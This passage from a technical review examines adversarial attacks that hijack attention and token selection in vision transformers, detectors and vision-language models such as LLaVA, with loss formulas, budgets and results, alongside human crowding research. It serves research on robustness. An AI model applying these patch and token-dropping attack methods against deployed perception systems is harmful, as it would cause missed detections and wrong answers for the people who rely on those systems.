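The reason is the softmax, the formula that turns scores into weights. When a score rises slightly, its weight $w$ rises at the rate $w(1-w)$. This rate is about 0.001 for a background patch with a weight of 0.001, compared with 0.25 for a position with a weight of 0.5. The attacker therefore receives almost no signal that the background could become important, even though raising its score by 6.9 would lift its weight from 0.001 to 0.5 if the other scores stayed the same.

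Lovisotto and colleagues avoided this by working on the scores before the softmax, where the gradient doesn't vanish. Their attack, Attention-Fool, puts an adversarial patch over one token, $i^*$, and maximises the average score that all $n$ queries give to its key:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} q_j\cdot k_{i^*}$$

up to a scaling factor. The attack combines this quantity across heads and layers in a way that favours capturing a few heads fully over nudging many. A variant uses only the query of the class token, the extra token in which these models gather evidence for the label.

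One key can attract almost every query because the queries often form one cluster and the keys another, far away. Moving a single key into the query cluster makes it the best match for nearly all queries. In a simulation, Lovisotto and colleagues defined success as at least 95% of queries placing at least 0.99 of their attention weight on one key. Success became easier when the layers that produce queries and keys had larger weights, and training makes those weights much larger.

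Soft attention never discards the target completely, but if a query places 0.99 of its weight on a distractor, only 0.01 is left for the rest of the image, including the target.

### Patches that capture attention

The first test used 1,000 ImageNet images and a 16 by 16 pixel patch in the top left corner. The patch covered 0.5% of a 224-pixel image, or 0.17% of a 384-pixel one. Each patch was optimized with 250 steps of PGD with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. For the last column, the attack added the class-token variant of the attention loss to the usual loss on the label.

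| Model | Clean accuracy | Label loss only | With attention loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, 384 pixels | 86.4% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B, 384 pixels | 82.0% | 41.7% | 40.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 49.0% | – |

Adding the attention loss made the patches much more effective against ViT-B at the higher resolution but barely changed their effect on DeiT-B. The label loss alone caused most of the drop in accuracy, so capturing attention strengthens these patches but isn't the main reason they work. ResNet-50, which has no attention, kept the most accuracy, although a patch at the centre might have lowered its accuracy more.

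The stronger evidence comes from DETR, a detection transformer that locates and labels every object in an image. It extracts features with a convolutional network and processes them with a transformer. The usual measure of a detector is mean average precision (mAP), a score out of 100 that rewards correct labels and well-placed boxes. Lovisotto and colleagues put a patch 64 pixels wide near the corner of each of 100 photographs, covering less than 0.64% of the image, and tried to make DETR miss the objects elsewhere. They ignored any box that lay mostly under the patch.

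| DETR's convolutional network | Clean | Label loss only | Attention loss only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.0 | 34.9 | 29.5 | 21.0 |
| ResNet-50, finer grid | 54.3 | 17.7 | 15.0 | 7.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 54.4 | 31.8 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| ResNet-101, finer grid | 56.7 | 34.7 | 10.2 | 4.2 |

The attack in the fourth column used no labels or boxes and only drew the queries in the transformer's first layer towards one token, yet it did more damage than the label loss in all four models. On the plain ResNet-101 version, adding the label loss did not make the attack any stronger. This is much closer to a demonstration of distraction than the bloodhound image is, because the attacker targeted only attention, the patch lay away from the objects, and the detector lost nearly all of them. The effect depends on patch size. Across the three sizes and four models tested, the attention-only attack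 beat the label loss in nine of twelve cases, and the exceptions were smaller patches on the ResNet-50 versions.

### Redirecting the points that a model samples

Attention-Fool needs every query to compare itself with every key. Deformable attention, a cheaper design, drops that comparison. Each query starts from a reference point $p$ in the image, predicts a few offsets $\Delta p_k$, often four, and reads features only at those places:

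$$a = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\; v(p + \Delta p_k)$$

The offsets determine where one query samples the image, roughly as a glimpse policy does for a whole model. They are still differentiable, and the model has many queries spread over the image, so it doesn't discard most of the image as a hard-attention model would.

*Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches* (Alam, Alouani and colleagues, 2023) found that patches in the style of Attention-Fool had little effect on deformable vision transformers, since no single key is available to all queries. The paper's own attack manipulates the offsets to reduce the squared distance between the sampled points and a location the attacker chooses, and raises the weights on those points. A reverse version moves the points away from a chosen location.

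Alam and colleagues' strongest design uses two patches. The first redirects the sampled points to the second, which contains noise that maximises the detection loss. They computed the patches on 360 images from MS-COCO and tested them on 40 others. Against Deformable DETR, the pair reduced average precision to 0 while altering less than 0.4% of the image. A single patch that attracted the points to itself and also maximised the detection loss did the same. Patches that only redirected the points, without using labels or the detection loss, had to be larger to seriously degrade detection.

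The attack also worked on a detector that combines seven camera views of the same scene. Sampled points can cross from one view to another, so the two patches could be in front of different cameras. Altering about 0.1% of the total view area reduced the detection score to 0.

These tests come close to attacking a fixation, but they used only 40 images and gave the attacker full access to the model. Alam and colleagues don't report results for a patch built from the detection loss alone, so it isn't clear how much redirecting attention added to the effect of the noise in the two-patch attack.

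### An attack with an attention map of its own

Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, presented an attack called AFOG at the ICCV computer vision conference. Despite the title, the attention that AFOG learns belongs to the attacker. It is a map $A$ with one weight for each pixel, which strengthens or weakens the perturbation $P$ there:

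$$x' = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\big(x + A\odot P\big)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the two maps pixel by pixel. The attack updates both maps using the same loss, which depends only on the predicted boxes and classes and doesn't include the detector's own attention. AFOG therefore optimizes where to perturb the image, not where the model attends. It also works on convolutional detectors that have no attention mechanism, cutting SSD-300's mAP from 76.1 to 0.5.

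AFOG lowered DETR from 42.1 to 4.1 mAP with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and ten steps. The learned map improved the attack by an average of 15% across twelve detection transformers, so the perturbation causes most of the accuracy loss even without the map.

DETR's attention changes under AFOG as a side effect. In one example, Yahn and colleagues plotted the attention from a point on an elephant. It covered the rest of the elephant before the attack but had lost that shape by the eighth step. In two failed attacks, the attention and the detections both stayed intact. This fits the idea that damaged attention causes missed objects, but the same pattern would appear if the perturbation damaged the features and this in turn changed the attention. The attention also didn't concentrate on a distractor in any of these examples.

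In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) made this side effect the goal of the attack. They recorded the attention scores of the tokens on detected objects, constructed a damaged version of those scores, and used PGD to push the attacked image's scores towards it. The attack has the same perturbation budget and number of steps as AFOG, and its loss never uses the detector's output. The table gives the mAP under attack for DETR and for DINO, a detector with deformable attention.

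| Attack | DETR | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1 | 56.8 |
| Random noise with the same budget | 39.9 | 56.2 |
| AFOG | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Equal scores everywhere | 0.97 | 4.73 |
| Scores in reverse order | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| Peak moved to the least-attended place | 2.48 | 1.59 |
| Scores shuffled at random | 2.58 | 9.22 |

All four kinds of damage nearly destroy detection in DETR, including one that spreads attention evenly. An attacker can therefore cause missed detections without pulling attention to a particular place, as long as attention no longer gathers useful context for the object.

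Jayasundara and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in attention itself. Their control doesn't fully establish this, because it uses random noise, which disrupts any part of a model only weakly. PGD can change the attention scores only by changing the features from which the model also computes its values, so it disrupts content as well as attention. A better comparison would be a perturbation optimised just as hard to disturb some other internal signal. The attack's lead over AFOG also narrows when the type of damage isn't chosen separately for each detector. When the attack aimed for equal attention scores on every detector, EVA, the largest of the eight, fell to 11.6 mAP, against 12.2 under AFOG.

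### How far does attention move, and does it have to?

Few of these studies measure the shift in attention directly. *DRIFT* (2026) does so for a robot controlled by π0, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Its adversarial patch made the gripper close almost at once, without approaching the bowl it was supposed to pick up. In the unaltered scene, 1.7% of the visual attention from the word "bowl" in the instruction went to the region where the patch would go. With the patch in place, that share rose to between 28% and 33% over the first three steps of the failed run, though the region covers only 3.5% of the image tokens. The shift is large, but it comes from a single run, and about two-thirds of the attention still went elsewhere.

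*When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) presents an attack designed to cause such a shift in the same type of model. Its loss compares each scene with and without the patch, rewarding increases in attention from action-relevant words to the patch and penalising increases to other regions.

It is less clear whether concentrated attention makes a model easier to attack. An attacker who controls a token with nearly all the weight controls the answer, but has to change many tokens if the weight is spread out. *PatchGuard: Adversarially Robust Anomaly Detection and Localization* (2025), which is unrelated to the earlier patch defence of the same name, makes this argument for transformers. It sorted brain scans into five groups and found that the model was less vulnerable on those where its attention was more widely spread, though the scans may differ in other ways that affect vulnerability. Deformable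 attention is a partial counterexample, since its few sampled points blocked Attention-Fool but let Alam and colleagues attack it another way.

A patch can also succeed without becoming the centre of attention. *IAP* (2025), which presents an attack whose patches are hard for people to notice, used Grad-CAM to find the point in each attacked image that most influenced the model's output. For the transformer Swin-B, this point was outside the patch in 81.3% of the attacked images, the highest share among the models tested. Grad-CAM estimates influence from gradients and does not measure attention weights, so the patch may still have altered them. But a defence that looks for patches at the peak of a Grad-CAM map would have missed most of the patches in the Swin-B test.

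## Have attackers targeted the step that selects what to process?

Soft attention can weaken the target but never removes it, whereas many newer transformers drop some image tokens partway through to save computation. Token selection is therefore the modern mechanism most similar to a glimpse policy, and attackers have targeted it directly. Early attacks wasted computation by making models keep tokens they would normally drop. Since January 2026, researchers have also made models drop tokens they need.

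### Making a model keep everything

A vision transformer compares every token with every other, so the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the number of tokens. In *DeSparsify*, Yehezkel, Zolfi and colleagues (2024) attacked three methods that reduce the number of tokens by an amount that depends on the image.

AdaViT adds a small decision network to the transformer's layers, which gives each token a yes or a no. A-ViT reads a stopping score for each token from a single neuron, adds up the scores layer by layer, and drops the token when the total gets close to 1. ATS has no trained parts of its own. It scores token $j$ by

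$$S_j = \frac{A_j\,\|v_j\|}{\sum_i A_i\,\|v_i\|}$$

where $A_j$ is the attention that the class token pays to token $j$ and $v_j$ is that token's value. ATS then lays the scores end to end on a line from 0 to 1, picks the tokens at evenly spaced points, and merges duplicates. Suppose four tokens have scores of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and ATS samples at 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8. The first three points all land on the first token, so only two tokens survive. If all four scores were 0.25, every token would survive.

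Yehezkel and colleagues used PGD to make the ATS scores more equal, and to push the A-ViT stopping scores towards zero and the AdaViT decisions towards yes. A second term in the loss kept the predicted label unchanged. They tested DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, on 1,000 ImageNet images with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table gives billions of operations per image, compared with 4.6 billion for the model without token selection.

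| Method | Operations, clean | Operations, attacked | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATS | 3.09 | 4.20 | 88.5% | 88.2% |
| AdaViT | 2.25 | 3.27 | 83.6% | 82.5% |
| A-ViT | 3.57 | 4.60 | 92.8% | 91.8% |

The attack on ATS increased the number of operations by 36%. Yehezkel and colleagues describe this as a 74% increase, but 74% is the share of ATS's saving that the attack cancelled. Energy use rose by 72%, but the time per image rose only from 12.8 to 13.8 milliseconds. The plain transformer took 10.9 milliseconds, so ATS was slower even without an attack.

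Ordinary PGD, which targets only the label, cut accuracy to about 1% with all three methods but changed the number of operations by at most 11%. Fooling the classifier and controlling how much the model processes were therefore almost separate attacks. But the operation count doesn't show which tokens the model kept, so ordinary PGD may still have changed the selection.

Patches are easier to notice. Yehezkel and colleagues also optimised a single patch for use on any image, 64 pixels wide and in the top left corner. With ATS, it raised the count to 3.68 billion operations but reduced accuracy to 4.6%. SlowFormer, a similar attack, also uses one patch for all images. *A Survey of Adversarial Efficiency Degradation for Vision Transformer* (2026) lists its accuracy losses as 76.5% to 78.2% on the same three methods. Both attacks optimise the patch to make the model keep more tokens, so the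 errors aren't evidence that the model dropped the target.

A simple defence is to cap the number of tokens in each layer at its usual average. This reduced the attacked ATS model's computation from 4.20 to 3.17 billion operations. But a capped layer has a limited number of places, so an attacker can push one token out by promoting another.

### Making a model discard what it needs

Multimodal models convert an image into tokens and pass them to a language model together with a question. Image tokens often make up about 80% of the input, so many systems rank them and keep only a fixed share. *Less Is More — Until It Breaks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that rank each token by the attention it receives from the words of the question.

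Zhang and colleagues first used random noise to separate the effect of bad selection from that of corrupted content. On noisy images, models that dropped tokens lost more accuracy than models that kept them all. The researchers then forced the model to keep the tokens it would have chosen from the clean image, while still giving it the noisy content. Accuracy returned almost to its level on clean images, so most of the damage came from the choice of tokens rather than the noise in the content.

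Their Compression-Aware Attack (CAA) exploits this weakness. It alters only the patches that the model originally ranked lowest, and pushes their scores $s_\ell$ above the scores $s_m$ of the most important tokens. The main part of its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = -\sum_{\ell\,\in\,\text{least}}\;\sum_{m\,\in\,\text{most}} \log \sigma(s_\ell - s_m)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when every unimportant token outscores every important one. Other terms reverse the order among the unimportant tokens and scramble their content. This is a distractor attack in the full sense, because the altered background takes the places that the target's tokens would have had.

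The main tests used a perturbation budget of 32/255 and FastV, a method that drops tokens at the language model's second layer. The table gives accuracy on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about which objects an image contains. The "ordinary attack" is a perturbation computed on the model with all its tokens.

| Attack | LLaVA, all tokens | LLaVA, 20% kept | Qwen2.5-VL, all tokens | Qwen2.5-VL, 20% kept |
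|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.8% | 88.4% | 95.5% | 82.0% |
| Random noise | 95.5% | 79.1% | 92.6% | 75.2% |
| Ordinary attack | 12.1% | 12.7% | 14.7% | 16.6% |
| CAA | 92.0% | 36.3% | 87.5% | 6.1% |

The CAA row is the strongest evidence so far that a lure can cause errors by controlling selection. Both columns use the same attacked images, and each model can usually answer correctly when it keeps all the tokens. In that case, the false ranking diverts attention for a few layers, but later layers return to the useful tokens. They can't do so if FastV has already dropped those tokens.

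Scrambled content might still explain part of the damage, because the surviving tokens are the ones the attack altered. Zhang and colleagues tested this on LLaVA by removing the attack's term that scrambles content. The compressed model still lost 59% of its accuracy on POPE, the same share as before. On TextVQA, which asks about text in images, the share fell from 71% to 62%. Wrong selection seems to cause most of the errors, although the remaining perturbation could also damage content.

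LLaVA was more vulnerable to CAA when it kept fewer tokens. With half the tokens, its accuracy on POPE fell from 95.2% on clean images to 60.5% under CAA. With a tenth, it fell from 74.0% to 15.9%. The ordinary attack was about equally effective whether or not the model dropped tokens.

CAA needs full access to the model. For attackers without it, Zhang and colleagues designed a version that adds a border around the image and computes the perturbation on a different model. The border covers about 30% of the patches and can change without limit, while the original image changes by at most 16/255. When the perturbation was computed on LLaVA and used against Qwen2.5-VL, it removed 53% of the compressed model's accuracy with 20% of tokens kept, but only 14% of the model's accuracy with every token kept. A person would easily notice a border that large, but might mistake it for a frame.

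In one test, removing random regions before processing raised accuracy under CAA only from 34% to 40%. Removing the regions that LLaVA ranked highest raised it to 67%, but cut accuracy on clean images from 84% to 66%.

### Smaller perturbations and less access

A budget of 32/255 is large. *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 2/255 and gave the attacker access only to the vision encoder, the network that turns the image into tokens. The attacker did not know the question, the language model, the compression method or the number of tokens kept.

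Their attack, FATA, takes the 64 tokens that receive the most attention in the clean image and minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i\in M} s_i \;+\; \Big(1-\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\cos(h_i, h_i^{\text{clean}})\Big)$$

Here $M$ is the set of 64 tokens, $s_i$ is the attention to token $i$, and $h_i$ is its feature vector. The first part makes these tokens look unimportant, and the second keeps their feature vectors pointing in the same direction as before. FATA attacks selection by suppressing the target rather than by creating a distractor.

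Yan and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 on four sets of 1,000 images, using only questions that the model answered correctly with the image but incorrectly with a black image. The table averages the results over the four sets and, where tokens were dropped, over four compression methods.

| Tokens kept | Clean | Attention loss only | CAA | FATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 (all) | 93% | 62% | 84% | 90% |
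| 192 | 90% | 57% | 83% | 85% |
| 64 | 83% | 48% | 78% | 74% |
| 16 | 58% | 31% | 54% | 42% |

The attention-only column shows how easily an experiment can confuse the two routes, because suppressing attention without protecting content caused a 31-point drop even when the model kept every token. The attacks on attention scores in detection transformers left the same uncertainty. FATA's second term largely removes it. Under FATA, the drop grows from 3.5 points when the model keeps all tokens to 15.6 points when it keeps 16.

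CAA did much worse here than in its developers' tests, and the damage even shrank from nine points to four as the model dropped more tokens. The budget was a sixteenth of the original and the compression methods were different, so it is unclear which change mattered more.

Yan and colleagues also counted errors that appeared only when the attack and compression were combined. They used questions that the model answered correctly on the clean image, with and without compression, and on the attacked image with all its tokens. At practical levels of compression, FATA caused errors on 22.1% of these questions and CAA on 15.7%. An attacker with little access can therefore cause these errors, but most answers stay correct under a perturbation this small. *Still There, No Longer Seen* (2026) presents another attack that works with access only to the vision encoder and without knowing the compression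 settings.

Dropping tokens can also make a model more robust. In *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2026) remove image tokens whose features lie far from those of the language model. They report fewer hallucinations and fewer successful jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules. This is compatible with the CAA result, because CAA disrupts rules that rank tokens by attention, while this rule removes unusual content.

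### The Foveated Dynamic Transformer

The Foveated Dynamic Transformer (FDT), the model in *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers*, combines token selection with a form of foveation. In each block, two successive small convolutions gather information from increasingly large neighbourhoods around every token. Their outputs and the original features provide three scales, and each token's query, key and value take a third of their channels from each scale. Every location gets the same mixture of scales, so the model has no blurred periphery, unlike a retina.

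A single linear layer then turns each query into two scores. If the first is higher, the block processes the token. Otherwise, the token passes unchanged to the next block, which chooses again. A wrong choice is therefore less final than in FastV. Skipped tokens can still influence the result, because the convolutions have already mixed their features into neighbouring tokens.

Without a limit, FDT tends to select everything. Its designers therefore add a budget loss to the usual classification loss:

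$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{budget}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big(\bar g_\ell - \beta\big)^2$$

$L$ is the number of blocks, $\bar g_\ell$ is the share of tokens that block $\ell$ selects, and $\beta$ is the target share. With $\beta = 0.5$, the trained model selected 56% of tokens and used 35% fewer multiply-add operations than DeiT-S.

The designers tested both models on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and report that FDT improved adversarial robustness by an average of 27%. This is a relative gain, as average accuracy rose from 26.3% to 33.3%. Those averages include a test with random noise. Over the twelve actual attacks, average accuracy rose from 22.3% to 29.7%.

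The next table shows the average across all 13 tests and the results for three attacks with a budget of 8/255. The one-step attack changes the image once, while Auto-PGD and PGD with momentum take ten steps.

| Model | Tokens selected | Clean | Average of 13 | One step | Auto-PGD | PGD with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 100% | 80.9% | 26.3% | 21.9% | 8.9% | 0.9% |
| FDT, β = 1.0 | 100% | 84.5% | 32.5% | 34.7% | 7.1% | 2.5% |
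| FDT, β = 0.5 | 56% | 81.9% | 33.3% | 24.9% | 15.2% | 3.1% |
| FDT, β = 0.2 | 29% | 75.4% | 45.9% | 32.0% | 46.7% | 16.6% |

The version that selects every token has almost the same average as the version with $\beta = 0.5$, so the average is little evidence that selection accounts for the 27%. Selection matters more against Auto-PGD, where accuracy rises from 7.1% to 15.2%. But under PGD with momentum, the $\beta = 0.5$ model's accuracy is only 3.1%, about two points higher than DeiT-S's.

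At $\beta = 0.2$, the gains look much larger, but the model may be less robust than it appears. Its accuracy is 46.7% under ten-step Auto-PGD but only 32.0% under the one-step attack, even though ten well-chosen steps should do at least as much damage as one step with the same budget. The longer attack probably does worse because the gradients it follows are unreliable.

The hard selection step could cause this. The designers computed every attack on the finished model, which selects a token by comparing two scores. As with FoveaTer's choice of fixation, this comparison gives an attacker no useful gradient, so any change the attacks made to the selection was almost certainly accidental. During training, they replaced the comparison with Gumbel-Softmax, which does provide gradients, but they didn't use it in the attacks. AdaViT's decision networks also use Gumbel-Softmax, and Yehezkel and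 colleagues attacked those decisions directly. An adaptive attack on FDT could try the same approach.

### Choosing a region before reading the pixels

*Policy-based Foveated Imaging and Perception* (Xiao, Ackermann et al., 2026) moves the choice of what to process into the camera. The prototype's 200-megapixel sensor produces too much data to read in full at video speed, so it supplies a low-resolution view of the whole scene and a small region at full resolution.

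A detector finds candidate objects in the low-resolution view, and a motion model predicts where each will be over the next few frames. A learned policy uses these predictions and earlier close-ups to choose which object to read in detail. The policy can choose only objects the detector has found, so it can't choose a target the detector misses, and a lure would have to register as an object in the low-resolution view to be selected.

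Losing the target could also do more harm with this camera than in a model that works on a stored image. A multimodal model that crops or zooms before answering can return to the original image if its first crop was wrong, but the camera never reads the fine detail outside its chosen region, so later processing can't recover it.

*Efficient Semantic Understanding from Digital Foveation* (Caccavella, Fra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that instead chooses regions with a fixed rule. It computes a saliency map from a small copy of the image, fixates on the highest point, suppresses that point and moves to the next. It labels the pixels in each glimpse and adds them to a map of the scene. With 16 fixations, it found 64.5% of the objects in a set of everyday scenes, about nine-tenths as many as a model that processed the full image. A lure could use up a fixation in such a system and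 leave another object undetected, even if the system labelled the lure correctly.

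## Do clutter and salient objects mislead these models, and people?

Any object in a scene can act as a distractor, even if nobody put it there to deceive. Glimpse-based models learn to ignore the kinds of irrelevant objects that appear in their training images, but this is little evidence that they will ignore unfamiliar kinds. Salient objects also draw people's attention and gaze, so human vision doesn't prove that a system that uses glimpses resists distraction.

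### Digits among fragments and letters

Mnih and colleagues also ran the recurrent attention model with four glimpses and with six in their test of digits among scattered fragments. The training and test images had the same kind of clutter. The table gives the error rates.

| Model | 60 pixels, no clutter | 60 pixels, four fragments | 100 pixels, eight fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 3.7% | 13.2% | – |
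| Convolutional network | 2.3% | 7.8% | 16.5% |
| Attention, 4 glimpses | 2.3% | 7.1% | 15.0% |
| Attention, 6 glimpses | 1.9% | 5.9% | 11.6% |
| Attention, 8 glimpses | 1.9% | 5.2% | 10.8% |

Clutter raised the error rates of the convolutional network and the attention model by a similar factor. On the smaller images, it multiplied the convolutional network's error rate by 3.4 and the attention model's by about 3. The attention model can't completely avoid a fragment of clutter by fixating elsewhere, because the widest patch of each glimpse covers most of a 60-pixel image.

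Most of the attention model's advantage came from its later glimpses. With four glimpses, it made 9% fewer errors than the convolutional network at both image sizes, and with eight it made about a third fewer. The convolutional network had only one convolutional layer, so a stronger baseline might have closed the gap. Later attention models did better on the 100-pixel task. *DRAW* (2015) reports significantly fewer errors with differentiable attention, and *Enriched Deep Recurrent Visual Attention Model for Multiple Object Recognition* (2017) reports less than half the error of the best earlier models.

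Hassler and colleagues (2026) used complete objects as distractors. Each 224-pixel image contains one handwritten digit and five handwritten letters of about the same size, at random positions. The square holding the digit covers only 1.6% of the image, and letters can partly overlap it.

FoAViS labelled 76.4% of the digits correctly after one glimpse at the centre. After four glimpses, it scored 99.4% with learned fixations, while a version trained and tested with random fixations scored 90.6%. A similar network with no glimpse policy, which received the whole image at 128 by 128 pixels, scored 99.5%, so it handled the letters as well as the learned policy did. The test letters were new examples, but every training image also contained letters, so these scores measure resistance to a familiar kind of distractor.

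### Why a policy learns to ignore only familiar clutter

REINFORCE shapes the glimpse policy only for situations that arise in training. For example, when the model's memory contains a trace of a digit fragment, runs that stay near the fragment often miss the complete digit and earn no reward, so the policy becomes less likely to stay there.

An unfamiliar object, such as a bright square, can put the model's memory in a state that never arose in training. The policy still outputs a location for the next glimpse, but it uses weights learned for other states, so the glimpse might land on the square or miss it.

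A policy can also learn a shortcut. The fragments in the 2014 images are 8 pixels wide and a digit's image is 28, so a policy that moved towards the largest group of strokes would earn much of the reward. A large letter would then attract its glimpses. This shortcut would not work on the images with five letters, because size doesn't distinguish the digit there.

In *Do Deep Neural Networks Suffer from Crowding?* (2017), Volokitin, Roig and Poggio tested how well training with clutter carries over to new arrangements of clutter. Crowding occurs when nearby objects, called flankers, make a target hard to recognise without covering it. The networks had a fixed fixation point and no glimpse policy, so the experiment tested only recognition.

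Volokitin and colleagues trained networks to recognise even digits, each flanked by two copies of an odd digit, one 120 pixels to each side. In test images with the same arrangement, the networks recognised the even digits better than isolated ones. When the spacing was doubled, accuracy fell below the level for isolated digits. Moving the flankers away should have made the task easier, so the networks had apparently learned the arrangement instead of a general ability to ignore flankers. Volokitin and colleagues concluded that robustness to all clutter would require training on every possible arrangement, which isn't feasible.

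### Crowding when resolution falls with distance

Volokitin and colleagues also trained networks on isolated digits and added flankers only in the test. Standard convolutional networks recognised the digits less well when there were more flankers or the flankers were closer. They compared these networks with an eccentricity-dependent model, which takes 11 nested crops around the centre of the image, from 60 to 1,920 pixels wide, and resizes each to 60 by 60 pixels. The model applies the same filters to every crop, then keeps the strongest responses across positions and crops.

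This model could recognise a digit at the centre despite flankers, but not a flanked digit in the periphery. A single flanker on the side nearer the centre impaired recognition as much as a flanker on each side. When the flanker was at the centre, the model tried to classify it instead of the target.

Both effects have the same cause. An object at the centre fills the smallest crops with bright strokes, and because the model keeps the strongest responses, those to the central object dominate. This protects a fixated target from clutter but also favours a fixated lure. When the researchers reduced the contrast of the smaller crops to balance the different scales, accuracy no longer depended on the target's position. However, the balanced model could not recognise digits placed on photographs of places, whereas the original could if the digit was near the centre.

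The standard convolutional network also failed on the photographs, but the comparison favours the eccentricity-dependent model. The digits were 120 pixels wide in images of 1,920 pixels, so shrinking the whole image to 60 pixels leaves a digit less than four pixels wide. In the eccentricity-dependent model, the same digit can fill an entire crop, so some of that model's advantage may come from receiving a larger image of the target.

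The type of flanker mattered too. Odd digits interfered with recognition slightly more than other handwritten characters, which look less like the targets. Printed letters interfered the most, even though they look least like handwritten digits. They have many edges and about twice as many white pixels, so they activate the filters strongly.

Human crowding is a poor guide to how far a distractor must be from a target to be harmless to a network. *Crowding in humans is unlike that in convolutional neural networks* (2019) describes five small, independently trained networks that identified isolated letters with 97% accuracy. Flankers disrupted them at almost every distance tested, much further away than they disrupt people. Flankers that the networks had not been trained on sometimes did more damage when they were further from the letter.

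### What learned fixations seek out

Where FoAViS learns to fixate depends on its task. When Hassler and colleagues trained it to classify ImageNet photographs, its fixations formed a ring around the centre, where the main object usually is. When they trained it to label every pixel of a scene, its fixations spread towards the periphery. An object useful for one task could therefore be a distractor in another.

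The researchers also compared learned fixations with a rule that fixates wherever the classifier's features respond most strongly. On ImageNet, FoAViS scored 68.5% with its own policy and 63.3% with random fixations. The feature rule scored 64.5%, or 66.7% when it could not return to areas near earlier fixations. Strong features are therefore a useful guide, especially if the model doesn't keep returning to the same areas.

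Part of the learned policy's lead comes from the rest of the network adapting to the fixations it receives in training. On a network trained with random fixations, the learned policy scored 66.3% and the feature rule with the restriction scored 65.6%, so the learned fixations were only slightly more informative.

On natural images, FoAViS learned to avoid places it had recently visited, without any reward for doing so. On the images of digits and letters, it tended to keep returning to the digit after finding it. This is harmless when the model has found the target, but a policy with this habit could also keep returning to a distractor.

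Extra glimpses sometimes turn a correct answer into a wrong one even without an attack. In one image, FoAViS correctly read a 9 after the first glimpse, but its other three fixations all landed on one location and it changed its answer to 8. For a photograph of a lion, the probability of the correct label fell from 95% after one glimpse to 2% after four, when the model answered "grey fox". Hassler and colleagues chose these examples because the predictions changed in unusual ways. On average, each additional glimpse improved the prediction.

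### When people have no time to look again

Foveated models imitate human vision, partly because researchers hope human vision is hard to fool. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested people who had too little time to move their eyes to a second point.

The researchers could not compute gradients through a human brain, so they used a transfer attack. They added a layer to each of ten convolutional networks to blur the periphery as the eye does, then computed perturbations that fooled all ten at once. The perturbation budget was 32/255, which is 16 times the budget in the Saccader test and large enough for people to notice.

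Each of the 38 participants fixated on a cross, saw an image for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), and then saw a rapid series of random patterns. They had to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. In some images the perturbation was upside down, which kept its overall statistics but broke its alignment with the picture. If the perturbations only made images harder to see, this version should have caused about as many errors as the upright one.

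| Choice | Participants | Less accurate than on clean images | Less accurate than with the flipped perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

Across the three tasks, participants were less accurate with the attack than with the flipped version in 61 of 91 cases, compared with about half expected by chance. Averaged over all trials, the difference was clear for pets and vegetables but borderline for spiders and snakes.

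In another condition, neither answer choice was correct. For example, participants might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. They chose the class the attacker had targeted significantly more often than half the time in all three tasks, so the perturbations influenced which mistake people made.

With unlimited time, people generally still recognised the original object. More glances may have helped them, as Choi and colleagues found they can help a model recover, but Elsayed and colleagues did not test whether eye movements caused the improvement. Extra time also allows more processing of what a person has already seen. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback and lateral connections in the brain may protect people. They also point out that people with unlimited time may be vulnerable to other perturbations, which attacks computed on feedforward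 networks would not find.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by showing everyone the images for longer but allowing only half the participants to move their eyes. If both groups recovered equally well, the extra fixations would not be the cause.

### When a salient object draws attention or the eyes

Extra time also gives people a chance to look in the wrong place. In a task that Jan Theeuwes introduced in the early 1990s, people search for an item with a unique shape, such as a green diamond among green circles, and report the direction of a line inside it. In some displays, one circle is red. The red circle slows participants down, even though it is irrelevant and they know what they are looking for.

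The delay depends on how predictable the distractor is. Theeuwes (2026), in *35+ years of the additional singleton task*, gives these approximate figures.

| Situation | Added response time |
|---|---|
| Target and distractor stay the same throughout | 20–30 milliseconds |
| Target and distractor features swap at random | 130 milliseconds |
| One unexpected distractor in the whole experiment | 370–580 milliseconds |

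The smallest delay persisted even after 2,000 trials of practice, although people dealt with a familiar distractor much faster than with an unexpected one. Theeuwes argues that the most salient item captures attention automatically, and that people then recognise the mistake and move on. Moving on takes longer if the distractor resembles the target.

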